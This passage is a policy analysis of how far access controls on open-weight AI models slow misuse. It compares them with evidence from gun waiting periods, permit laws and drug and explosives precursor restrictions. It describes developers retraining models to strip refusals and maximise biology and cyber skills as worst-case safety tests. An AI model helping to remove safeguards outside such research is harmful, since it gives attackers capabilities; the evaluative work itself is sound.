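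The removal had a small effect compared with the model's overall improvement. The score rose 48 points from K3's 33%, and would have risen 57.5 points without the removal. The two models came out about three months apart, so if progress was steady, the removal set the newer model back by roughly two weeks. Hacking also relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

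It is also unclear how long the effect will last. K3.1 Pro has the same foundation as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably retains whatever the foundation had learned about cyberattacks. Someone with the right data, computing power and expertise could train the missing skill back in, which would be a modest obstacle for a state but a real one for a novice. A larger limit is that Moonshot controls only its own models, and attackers can use GLM-5.3 instead. Removing the skill lengthens the overall lag only if the developers of all the best open-weight models do it.

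Limits on computing power work even on developers who don't want to cooperate. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and US rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could avoid importing these chips by using them in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to advanced chips overseas, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

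In the earlier example, a leading open-weight model was released every six months, and the average wait was eight months. If the interval doubles to a year and each new model still matches a five-month-old hosted one, the average wait becomes 11 months. It would probably be longer, because a company short of computing power would also struggle to match such a recent model.

That is the effect if there is only one open-weight developer. If three take turns, so that one of them releases a leading model every two months, the average wait is six months, and doubling all their intervals raises it only to seven. So the rule might lengthen the lag less than Moonshot's forecast suggests, unless it also makes each release weaker. The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect, and Moonshot's forecast is not neutral, because the company dislikes the rule.

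If Chinese developers slowed down, developers elsewhere could fill some of the gap. Reflection's Beam beats every other Western open-weight model on a set of cyber challenges, but it does not beat the best Chinese models. The lag would then depend on models like Beam, so open-weight models would at first take longer to catch up.

The lag could also lengthen if hosted models get better at skills that are harder to copy. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle as the leading companies move from programming into specialised fields such as law and accounting, where much of the training data is private. For now, trailing companies can often buy the same training material later at a steep discount. Lambert therefore thinks people overestimate the importance of distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers. If so, better defences against fraudulent accounts would lengthen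 the lag less than their supporters hope.

### The moving baseline

When deciding whether an open-weight model is safe to release, many developers now ask how much it adds to what people can already get. The answer depends on the baseline they use.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for measuring marginal risk, which is the risk that open-weight models add to what already exists. They start with a specific threat, then ask how much risk exists without open-weight models, what defences are already in place, how much risk the models add and how easily people can defend against the added risk. Finally, they state their assumptions. When they applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

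Almost any capable tool looks dangerous unless it is compared with what attackers can already get elsewhere. A model that explains how a disease spreads may help an attacker, but so may a textbook. If attackers lose nothing when a developer withholds the model, withholding it harms only the people with legitimate uses for it.

OpenAI used both a marginal comparison and a fixed limit to assess its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Anyone could retrain the model after release, so they did not rely on tests of the ordinary version. They trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might, and tested those.

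Even the retrained versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the level the company classes as high risk in both fields. At most, they slightly advanced what open-weight models could do in biology. These results contributed to the decision to release the model. The model also appears to have added little by Epoch AI's general index, where it scored 141 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released 11 days earlier, scored 146.

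A year later, in 2026, Reflection included gpt-oss-120b among the 12 open-weight models it used as a baseline for Beam. The others included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are much more capable. Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which means it judged that Beam does not materially expand these threats compared with similar open-weight models.

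Part of the evidence came from a trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical background. Reflection gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous virology project, using only their assigned model. An expert then marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
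| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, and Reflection does not claim that it is. It concludes only that neither model gives novices material help. Of the 20 participants, 17 scored zero, which supports that conclusion for this task and these people. But with so many zeros, the trial can't show much about which model is more dangerous. The trial also had no group without AI, so it did not measure uplift over using the internet alone.

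Beam's low scores may also reflect its refusals more than its knowledge. It refused 64.6% of high-risk requests in a separate biology test, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on two tests of practical knowledge about viruses and other pathogens. The participants used a pre-launch version of Beam that had not been retrained to stop refusing, so OpenAI's method is more informative about what a model can do without refusals.

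To test cyberattack skills, Reflection used 50 hacking challenges from the security company Irregular. The two best models solved 31 each. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. Reflection judged this to be in line with comparable open-weight models. A model gets Reflection's top risk rating, "Critical", if it contributes decisively to serious harm that would have been impossible with an existing open-weight model or with a leading model that lacks robust safeguards. Under this definition, one company's weak safeguards make it easier for the next company's model to avoid the top rating.

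### Whether small steps add up

The main objection to marginal comparison is that risk accumulates. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises expected harm by less than 5%, and ten developers in turn release models that each raise it by 4%. Every release passes, because each model is compared with a baseline that includes the earlier releases. Together they raise expected harm by 48%, though no one decided that an increase of that size was acceptable.

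Defenders of the approach can reply that each developer controls only its own release. If the tenth developer had held back, the harm would still have been 42% higher, and its customers would have gone without the model. Adding up the steps also ignores that people repair software and improve their defences between releases, so ten small steps over several years may do less damage than one large step.

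Lambert made a related argument about Mythos Preview in October 2026. Lambert thinks that if its weights had become public in April, this would have accelerated existing trouble more than it created a new level of risk, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious software flaws then came to light, along with more reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely keeps to this view but admits to being nervous about it. A month or two is little time to judge a model that nobody can withdraw once its weights are public.

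The reply works for a developer that is actually following others. It is weaker when several developers cite one another's releases, because each release becomes a reason for the others to go ahead. It also can't justify releasing a model that is clearly ahead of all other open-weight models, because there is no comparable earlier release and the new model itself raises the baseline.

A fixed limit would solve part of this problem. A developer could compare its model both with the latest alternatives and with a standard that does not change, such as what people could do at the start of 2025 or a level of ability that it will never release. OpenAI's study came close to this, since gpt-oss-120b had to stay below the company's high-risk level as well as add little to what existing models could do. But once other open-weight models have passed the limit, a developer that keeps to it gives up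 a product and prevents little harm. A fixed limit would therefore work best as a rule for all developers, but no such rule binds them across countries today.

As open-weight models improve, controls on hosted models can withhold less from attackers. GLM-5.3 has passed GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's cyber index, so strict controls on GPT-5.4 now keep little from anyone who can run GLM-5.3, though they still burden honest users. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Controls on those two models still withhold something from attackers, until an open-weight model reaches that score.

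## What firearm controls show about deterring and delaying buyers

Evidence about AI misuse comes mostly from attackers who kept going, so it can't show how many people a control stopped. Research on American gun laws can come closer to estimating that number, because states adopt and repeal these laws at different times and officials count deaths whether or not a law affected them. If a law makes some would-be killers give up, homicides should fall compared with other states, even though nobody can identify the people who gave up.

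Gun laws also differ in the friction they add. Waiting periods add mainly delay, while permit laws add screening as well.

### Waiting periods and homicide

A waiting period is a required delay, typically two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) suggests three ways it could prevent a killing. The buyer's anger may pass, the opportunity to use the gun may pass, or someone with a short-lived motive may decide not to buy one.

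Luca and colleagues collected every change to state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014 and used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that didn't. Suppose gun homicides fall from 10 to 7 per 100,000 people in states that adopt a waiting period, and from 10 to 8 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the law is the extra fall of 1 per 100,000. They also adjusted for poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, among other things.

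"Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths" (2017) estimates that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so there was no sign that killers switched weapons.

States choose when to pass laws, so something else that affects homicide may change at the same time. The federal Brady Act partly avoids this problem because it imposed a five-day wait for handguns on 19 states that had not chosen one. The requirement ran from February 1994 to November 1998, though some of those states soon replaced it with instant background checks. Using only the years around this change, Luca and colleagues again found a 17% reduction.

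The Brady Act also required background checks, which makes the effect of its waiting period harder to isolate. Some states got the checks without the waiting period, and the 17% estimate relies on that difference. Without adjusting for background checks and the other factors, the estimate drops to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant.

Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, studied many of the same laws with a similar method. They found that purchase delays reduced firearm suicides by 2% to 5% but had no statistically significant effect on homicides. The detailed homicide figures in the table come from the working-paper version, and the intervals are based on the standard errors each group published.

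| Analysis | Years | Change in gun homicides | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, main result | 1977–2014 | −17% | −28% to −5% |
| Luca and colleagues, with state trends | 1977–2014 | −12% | −20% to −3% |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act years | 1990–1998 | −17% | −27% to −5% |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | −5% | −11% to +2% |

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A fall of between 5% and 11% is consistent with every row.

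### Why the estimates differ

Edwards and colleagues allow each state its own long-run homicide trend, but Luca and colleagues do not in their main result. Without these trends, a decline in homicide that began before a state adopted a waiting period could be mistaken for an effect of the law. Adding them lowers Luca and colleagues' estimate from 17% to 12%, which accounts for nearly half the gap between the two groups' estimates.

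They also disagree about which states had a waiting period. Edwards and colleagues list Arizona, Ohio and South Carolina as having a five-day wait from 1994 to 1998. Luca and colleagues found that Ohio and South Carolina had instant background checks, so buyers there did not have to wait, and that Arizona introduced them in October 1994. Counting states as having a delay when they had none would make waiting periods look less effective than they are.

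Edwards and colleagues give another reason to expect little effect on homicide. They cite 1995 research in which around 80% of criminal offenders reported getting their guns through secondary or illegal markets, which a waiting period at a gun shop does not directly affect.

Suppose the 80% figure also holds for people who commit gun homicides. To cut all gun homicides by 17%, waiting periods would have to prevent 85% of the killings by the other 20%, which is hard to believe. A 5% cut would require them to prevent 25% of those killings.

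The assumption may be wrong, because the figure is old and covers offenders in general. Someone who kills in a sudden rage may be more likely than a career criminal to have bought the gun legally. Waiting periods could also reduce the number of guns that later pass from legal owners to offenders. Even so, the calculation makes the smaller estimates more plausible than the 17%.

If delay mainly stops crimes of passion, killings of partners should fall the most. Edwards and colleagues found no evidence of an effect on these killings, but the test was weak. Given their standard errors, gun killings of partners could have fallen by 28% or risen by 17%.

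The fifth and final planned edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* (RAND, 2026) covers 207 studies and rates the evidence on each law as limited, moderate or supportive, the strongest rating. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), the review finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce firearm homicides.

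That combination is odd, because a waiting period should reduce total homicides by reducing those committed with guns. The ratings measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so the difference may only reflect which outcomes the best studies measured. RAND's review supports the claim that delay prevents some killings, but it doesn't establish how many.

### Delay and impulsive buyers

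The clearest evidence that delays deter impulsive buyers comes from a six-month surge in US demand for guns in 2012 and 2013. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) compared states where buyers could take a handgun home immediately with states where they had to wait. Handgun sales rose less in the states with delays, probably because fewer impulsive people bought guns there.

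Homicide rates in those states were also 2% lower, relative to the other states, over the same period. The lower sales coincided mainly with fewer impulsive assaults, as one would expect if the delay had deterred people acting on a passing feeling.

The 2% measures what happened during six months when many extra people wanted guns and guns bought earlier were still in circulation, so it isn't directly comparable to the 17% that Luca and colleagues found. But Koenig and Schindler's study is more useful for understanding why delay works, because it follows purchases as well as deaths.

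The results for suicide also fit the idea that a short delay can outlast an impulse. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary of a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, reports a reduction of about 5% in gun suicides and 2% in all suicides. Luca and colleagues found a 7% to 11% reduction in gun suicides in their main analysis, but the effect disappeared when they included both state trends and their other adjustments.

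A longer delay may add little. Edwards and colleagues found no statistically significant further reduction in suicides or homicides when states required a wait of a week or more. Only a few states changed the length of their waiting periods, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit. If the purpose is to let an impulse pass, the first days probably matter most, and a much longer wait would mainly burden lawful buyers.

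Delay also works better where alternatives are scarce. Edwards and colleagues ranked states by background checks per person, a rough measure of how many guns people buy. Waiting periods had their largest effect on firearm suicides in the half of states with the fewest checks, and no distinguishable effect in the other half. They suggest that where guns are common, people can more easily get one without a licensed dealer.

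Geography has a similar effect. Arnold and Priestley found the largest reductions in counties far from any state without a waiting period. People were not randomly assigned to counties, so other differences between border and inland areas may play a part, but this pattern is what we would expect if some buyers near the border went to a state without a waiting period instead.

Some people may respond to what they believe the law is. Edwards and colleagues found in their working paper that the reduction in firearm suicides lasted about a year after states dropped their waiting periods. One explanation they give is that buyers or sellers hadn't yet learned of the change.

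### Permit laws and ordinary buyers

Most people who buy a gun have a lasting reason to want one, so they put up with a few days' delay. Permit-to-purchase laws require buyers to get a permit first, which usually involves stricter screening than a check at the shop.

Researchers have focused particularly on Connecticut, which adopted such a law in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed one in 2007. Studying one state at a time makes it harder to find a fair comparison. The public health researcher Daniel Webster and his colleagues compared Connecticut with a weighted mix of states whose earlier homicide trends had closely matched its own (Medical Xpress, 2015). They used this mix to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the law.

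Connecticut Public (2019) cites the first estimate for Connecticut, a 40% reduction in gun homicides over ten years. Slides by Webster (2022) give later estimates for both states, from a 2020 study he co-wrote.

| State and change | First estimate of gun homicides | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, adopted a permit law | 40% lower over 10 years | 28% lower over 22 years |
| Missouri, repealed a permit law | 25% higher | 47% higher |

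The estimates agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. With a longer follow-up, Connecticut's estimate shrank and Missouri's nearly doubled. The later estimates are not necessarily better, because more of the change in a state over a longer period can come from events unrelated to the law.

Webster and his colleagues also ran the Connecticut comparison on 32 other states, as if each had passed the law in the same year. None had a larger fall relative to its own counterfactual. If the law had made no difference and the 33 states were otherwise alike, Connecticut would have had about a 3% chance of having the largest fall. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something else that happened in Connecticut could still explain part of the fall.

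RAND has become more confident that permit laws reduce homicides, though Napoletano reports that it still rates the evidence "limited". That caution seems right because the largest estimates depend on two states.

Permit laws are also an imperfect test of screening, because applicants have to wait. The legal maximum time for issuing a permit ranged from three days in Nebraska to six months in New York, according to Edwards and colleagues. A person with a violent plan might fail the screening, lose patience or not apply for fear of leaving a record, and the effect on the homicide rate would be the same in each case.

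When Luca and colleagues accounted separately for permits, their estimate for waiting periods barely changed, and permits showed no clear effect. This second result is only weak evidence that permits have no effect, because the study was designed to measure waiting periods and its estimate for permits was imprecise.

Instant background checks screen buyers with little delay. Cassandra Crifasi, a Johns Hopkins researcher, said in the Connecticut Public report that background checks alone had not been shown to reduce gun violence. RAND's latest review, however, found moderate evidence that checks by licensed dealers reduce firearm homicides. Napoletano adds that the checks' effect shrinks when enforcement is poor or people can easily avoid them.

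### Illegal markets and determined buyers

Stricter rules for licensed gun shops may still matter even if most offenders get their guns elsewhere, because buying illegally has its own drawbacks. Cook, Ludwig and colleagues (2007) studied these drawbacks in Chicago in *Underground Gun Markets*. They used interviews with gang members, gun dealers, thieves, police and teenagers, surveys of people recently arrested in 22 cities, and records of deaths, robberies and confiscated guns.

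"Underground Gun Markets" found considerable transaction costs in Chicago's underground gun market, meaning the money, time and risk that a deal requires beyond the value of the gun. The most likely reason is that the market is both illegal and thin, with so few buyers, sellers and sales that people struggle to find out who is selling, what a fair price is and whom they can trust.

Gangs can make guns easier to get for some people. But in an earlier version of the study, published in 2005, Cook and colleagues found that gang leaders mostly limit supply to their own members, because wider sales could hurt the gang's other business. Even members usually borrow or rent the guns, with conditions attached. So a determined person without the right connections may still find it very hard to get a gun.

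This friction makes controls on legal sales more effective. By the earlier formula for an attacker's loss, offenders would lose almost nothing from rules for shops if illegal guns were as cheap and easy to get as legal ones. In Chicago, illegal guns were much more expensive and harder to get, at least for people outside the gangs.

Legal controls can also reduce the supply of guns on the illegal market, since many illegal guns were once legal. In states with permit laws, fewer guns pass from legal owners to criminals. A rule that applies only to shops may therefore make guns harder to get even for offenders who never enter one.

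This evidence doesn't show that determined buyers usually fail. Cook and colleagues studied how difficult and expensive it was to buy a gun in the market, but they didn't measure what share of people gave up, and many of the people they interviewed had gained access to it. A waiting period is even less of an obstacle to someone who plans ahead, because that person has time to wait.

### What carries over to AI

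Like a gun law, a wait or an identity check on a hosted model may deter someone acting on a passing impulse, and it should work best when alternatives are hard to find. The gun studies suggest that a short wait could achieve most of this effect, so a long one would need another justification, such as giving the provider time to check the applicant.

A 5% or 17% reduction in gun homicides is no basis for predicting how much misuse an account check would prevent. A buyer can use a gun as soon as they receive it, so a waiting period comes just before the moment of danger, whereas someone may open an account with an AI model weeks before an attack.

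Open-weight models differ more sharply from guns because people can copy them without limit. A gun law that stops 99 out of 100 would-be attackers is a partial success, because only one of them gets a gun. If a control on a model's weights stops 99 out of 100, the one who gets the weights can publish a copy for the rest to download. Withholding weights therefore works only if it stops everyone who would share them.

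Open-weight models also differ from guns in Chicago's thin market, where a buyer has to track down a secretive seller and trust a stranger who may cheat them or inform the police. A developer of an open-weight model wants people to find it and publishes it openly, often with instructions and test results. The difficulty is in running the model and getting useful work out of it.

Illicit resale of access to hosted models falls somewhere between the two. Buyers run some of the same risks as buyers of illegal guns, but one seller can supply many people at once. Customers also have to keep buying access as they use the model, whereas a gun lasts for years. Repeat business gives sellers a reason to advertise and build a reputation, so this market is probably easier to use than the gun market Cook and colleagues described.

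Waiting periods for guns seem to work best far from states without them. Distance also offers less protection to AI access controls, because an internet user is equally close to every provider. If one company or country adds a delay and others don't, users who want to avoid it don't have to travel.

Privately made firearms are a closer parallel to open-weight models, because they don't have to pass through a dealer as finished guns. A federal rule extends dealer controls to some of them, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 2025. The rule's effect on gun crime would be better evidence about controls on open-weight models than the effect of a waiting period. The parallel is still imperfect, because someone has to make each gun and copying a model takes almost no work.

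The comparison with guns makes AI controls look weaker than they are in one respect. A gun dealer has no control over a gun after selling it, so the law has to stop a dangerous buyer before the sale. The provider of a hosted model can keep monitoring what a customer does and close the account months later. Gun laws provide evidence about checks made before access is granted, but very little about monitoring afterward.

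It would also be hard to evaluate AI controls the way researchers evaluate gun laws. Thousands of people die in gun homicides each year, yet experts still disagree about whether waiting periods reduce these deaths by 5% or 17%. There is much less evidence on mass shootings because they are so rare. Napoletano reports that RAND found at most limited evidence that any law makes them less frequent or less deadly, and that the evidence for most laws was inconclusive. AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks would be rarer still, so death rates are unlikely to show whether a control has prevented one.

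Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but a fair comparison group would be hard to find because providers often introduce a safeguard for all users at once, and an attacker in one country can hit victims in another. A provider could introduce an identity check in some countries before others and compare the number of clearly harmful requests, but the comparison would miss people who switched to another model.

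## What happened when precursor chemicals were restricted

Unlike some gun buyers, who change their minds during a waiting period, drug producers rarely give up when a control delays them, because their customers keep paying them. Restrictions on precursors, the chemicals that become part of a finished drug, therefore show how quickly determined suppliers recover from a control.

### The 1995 supply shock

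In the mid-1990s, American methamphetamine production depended on two medicinal ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Making them takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so the supply came from few producers. Some chemical companies sold the ingredients to illegal laboratories. Between May and December 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized over 25 tonnes of them from three such companies, according to the US Department of Justice.

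Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened to the drug market and to people's health.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
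| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. But there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price returned to its old level in four months, but the drug was still less pure than before, so buyers were probably getting less of it for their money. Hospital admissions are a better measure than price of how long the public benefited.

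A temporary shock can still prevent a lot of harm. If hospital admissions immediately fell by half and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the total reduction would equal about four and a half months of normal admissions. The actual rise was probably less steady, but any later recovery in the market did not undo the earlier reduction in harm.

The DEA could disrupt the market so much because a few companies supplied most of it. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, concluded that this success might be hard to repeat for drugs with less centralised supply.

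It is also unclear how much of the shock the seizures caused, because a federal law that tightened controls on the same ingredients took effect in August 1995. James K. Cunningham, who led a series of twelve studies of precursor laws, credited this law with a 48% fall in California's hospital admissions and a 51% fall in its methamphetamine arrests. Those figures are so close to Dobkin and Nicosia's that the two groups were probably measuring the same fall and attributing it to different causes.

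### Limits on cold medicine

Producers responded to the controls of the 1990s by finding sources that the law didn't yet cover. By 2004, many small American laboratories relied on cold medicines from ordinary shops. Over the next two years, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of customers' reach. Most of these states also required identification, and 24 required shops to record buyers in a logbook.

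In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) compare states that adopted the laws at different times and estimate that the laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. They find no evidence that people used less methamphetamine.

A 2013 draft by Dobkin and colleagues found that the laws clearly reduced the number of small and medium-sized laboratories, but the 22% fall among the largest was not statistically significant. Prices showed no clear change, and purity, if anything, rose. Workplace drug-test data, which ran to April 2006, were precise enough to rule out a change in use of more than about 10% up to that point.

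The laboratories supplied too little of the market for their loss to affect users much. The draft estimates that the laws cut production capacity within a state by 26%. According to the DEA, smaller domestic laboratories made about 35% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004. If their output fell in proportion to capacity, the country lost about 9% of its supply, which producers in Mexico could replace.

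*Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* (Freylejer and Orr, 2023) found that precursor controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the US by between 114% and 190%. Imports then rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in the areas closest to the Mexican border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away.

Freylejer and Orr estimate that prices still rose by 30% to 35% near the border and by 40% to 55% far from it, whereas Dobkin and colleagues found no clear rise anywhere. But both groups think imports made up for much of the lost production. Freylejer and Orr estimate that imports prevented 62% to 83% of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused. This fits the earlier formula for an attacker's loss. Domestic production became more than twice as expensive, but buyers could lose at most the difference between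 the domestic drug and the imported one.

Some states went further and required a prescription. Mississippi did so in 2010, and police then found 50% to 77% fewer laboratories, depending on the study. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on prices there. They concluded that prescription laws can close small laboratories but are unlikely to change use much, since production may move out of state.

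Oregon had introduced a similar rule in 2006, and reports credited it with a large decline in the number of laboratories. But James K. Cunningham and colleagues showed in *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products* that most of the decline came months before the rule took effect, and that nearby states had similar declines. A simple comparison of the years before and after the rule had made it look effective.

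### Which controls worked

The broadest comparison, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions in five countries. It rated 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

| Target | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Companies supplying illegal producers | 2 | 2 |

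These counts make retail controls look more useful than they were. An intervention could count as effective if it reduced the number of laboratories, even if the drug stayed as cheap and available as before. The review also counts the 1995 law and the 1995 action against suppliers as separate successes.

Some restrictions failed because they covered chemicals that producers weren't using. Others, like the limits on cold medicine, affected small producers while large ones bought their ingredients elsewhere. Still others failed because suppliers switched to new sources or routes.

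In several countries, production shifted from small producers to larger ones. The Czech Republic tightened its controls in 2009, when small producers dominated its market, but neither arrests nor poisonings fell. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved. According to Giommoni and colleagues, these new suppliers got their ingredients from neighbouring countries with weaker rules. A control can therefore remove the least capable producers and leave the market to groups that are harder to stop.

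New Zealand's experience also points to imports. Methamphetamine there has become more than 40% cheaper since 2009, despite restrictions on cold medicine, according to *Pseudoregulation*, an opinion piece from the think tank NZ Initiative. Prices rose when the country closed its borders during the pandemic, then returned to normal. The piece has no comparison country, so it can't show what prices would have been without the restrictions.

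Restrictions on the chemicals used to make heroin and cocaine seem to have had longer-lasting effects than those on methamphetamine precursors. After a 1989 US law restricted chemicals used to make both drugs, the price of heroin rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%. The effects lasted two to five years for heroin and one to two years for cocaine. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the methamphetamine supply recovers faster because producers can change ingredients and move their operations more easily.

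They say the effects of restrictions on methamphetamine usually lasted four months to two years, but in one of their cases the effects appear to have lasted much longer. In 2007, Mexico closed a pharmaceutical company that it suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally. Treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. The share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35%, and it had only partly recovered by 2014.

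As Mexican controls made pseudoephedrine scarce, less potent kinds of methamphetamine also became more common in the US for a time. Suppliers had found a substitute, but it was inferior, so the controls still hindered them after they switched.

Suppliers adapt faster to newer controls. Some producers now use chemicals designed to fall outside the law, which often have no legitimate use. None of the studies in the review covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind many recent American overdose deaths. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) reports that observed shipments of precursors to Mexico fell as the country tightened its controls. But suppliers can mislabel or reroute shipments, so actual shipments may have fallen less than observed ones.

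### Doubts about the longest-lasting effects

The most impressive result in this research came after December 2006, when the US restricted a chemical used in cocaine production by changing the paperwork required of chemical companies. Cocaine then doubled in price, its purity fell by 35%, and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over the following seven years. If the rule caused all this, it achieved more than most drug enforcement ever has.

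Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, doubts the findings of James K. Cunningham's team partly because of their timing. The team's studies found an effect as soon as the rule began, yet cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street. The team explains the immediate effect by saying that producers had no stockpiles of the chemical, but dealers in New York would still have been selling cocaine made long before the shortage.

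A new Colombian defence minister took office in July 2006 and moved resources from destroying crops to disrupting cocaine production and trafficking. Cocaine seizures rose by 60% between 2006 and 2009, and laboratory closures rose by 26%. Either this shift or the chemical restrictions could have raised American cocaine prices, and the two came only five months apart.

Other results are hard to reconcile. Canada introduced three sets of controls within about a year. Methamphetamine in the US became purer after the first two and less pure after the third, although the first two covered more important ingredients. The team dated Mexico's tighter controls to November 2005 in two studies but to January 2005 in a third. In January, Mexico had only decided to tighten them, and that date happened to match a sudden change in the data. Giommoni found no evidence of deliberate manipulation but thinks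 the team should explain the choice.

Giommoni finds the results for American methamphetamine laws in the 1990s convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia's work supports them. The evidence is therefore stronger for a large shock followed by recovery within about 18 months than for effects that last many years.

*Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* concludes that the controls probably did more good than harm at first. The benefits shrank as illegal producers adapted, but lawful buyers, such as people with colds, still had to live with the restrictions.

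### Controls on explosives precursors

Studies can measure the effects of restricting drug precursors because millions of people use drugs. Bombings are much rarer, so it is harder to measure whether restricting explosive precursors prevents them.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying or possessing certain chemicals above set concentrations. For some of these chemicals, a member state can license higher concentrations to people with a legitimate need, after considering their background and whether a safer product would do. Businesses and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions, including failed attempts, within 24 hours. This duty also covers some chemicals that anyone may still buy.

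A 2017 European Commission review of an earlier version of these rules found that less of the restricted material was on the market and that sellers were reporting more suspicious transactions. These findings suggest that businesses were following the rules, but they don't measure how many attacks the rules prevented.

In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, compared several ways the US could restrict sales, but it lacked the data to estimate how many attacks each would prevent. It recommended considering controls on several chemicals together, since an attacker who can't get one may use another. Drug producers had switched to other chemicals in response to narrow controls.

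The data are weak because bombings are rare. Suppose a country averages one bombing every two years and introduces a control meant to halve that rate. Over the next five years, the expected number of bombings would be 2.5 if the control had no effect and 1.25 if it worked as intended. Chance could easily hide the difference, since there would be a 29% probability of one bombing or none even if the control did nothing, and a 13% probability of three or more even if it halved the rate.

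Combining many countries would give more data, but their policing, politics and number of plots also change over time. An attacker who can't get a chemical may use a knife or a vehicle instead. Bombings could then fall by more than total attacks, though the substitute attacks might kill fewer people.

### How a purchase can reveal a plot

Supplier reports can help even when a restriction would not stop the buyer. In 2011, a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas, and a court later convicted him of planning a bomb attack. He might have found the chemical elsewhere, but the report gave investigators his name while he was still preparing.

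Drug controls provide some evidence of the same benefit. Dobkin and colleagues describe anecdotal reports that police visited people whose names appeared repeatedly in the logbooks for cold medicine. If the logbooks helped police find laboratories, the 36% estimate is too low, because it is based on the laboratories police discovered. In the draft's example, if the number of laboratories falls by 50% and each remaining one becomes 10% more likely to be found, discoveries fall by only 45%.

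In 2005, the Australian state of Queensland introduced an electronic system for recording pseudoephedrine sales. Arrests for supplying drugs rose for at least a year, but arrests for producing them did not change significantly. The system may have helped police find suppliers, although changes in police practice could also explain the rise. Discoveries of drug laboratories increased after 90% of pharmacies had joined, which could mean better detection, more laboratories or both.

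Reports also create work, since most unusual purchases are innocent. Suppose a million people buy a chemical in a year and ten of them are planning an attack. If sellers report half of the plotters and one in every thousand other customers, police receive about 1,005 reports, of which five concern real plots. Following up on them all might be an excellent use of police time if a quick check can rule out most of the innocent customers, but much less useful if each report needs weeks of investigation.

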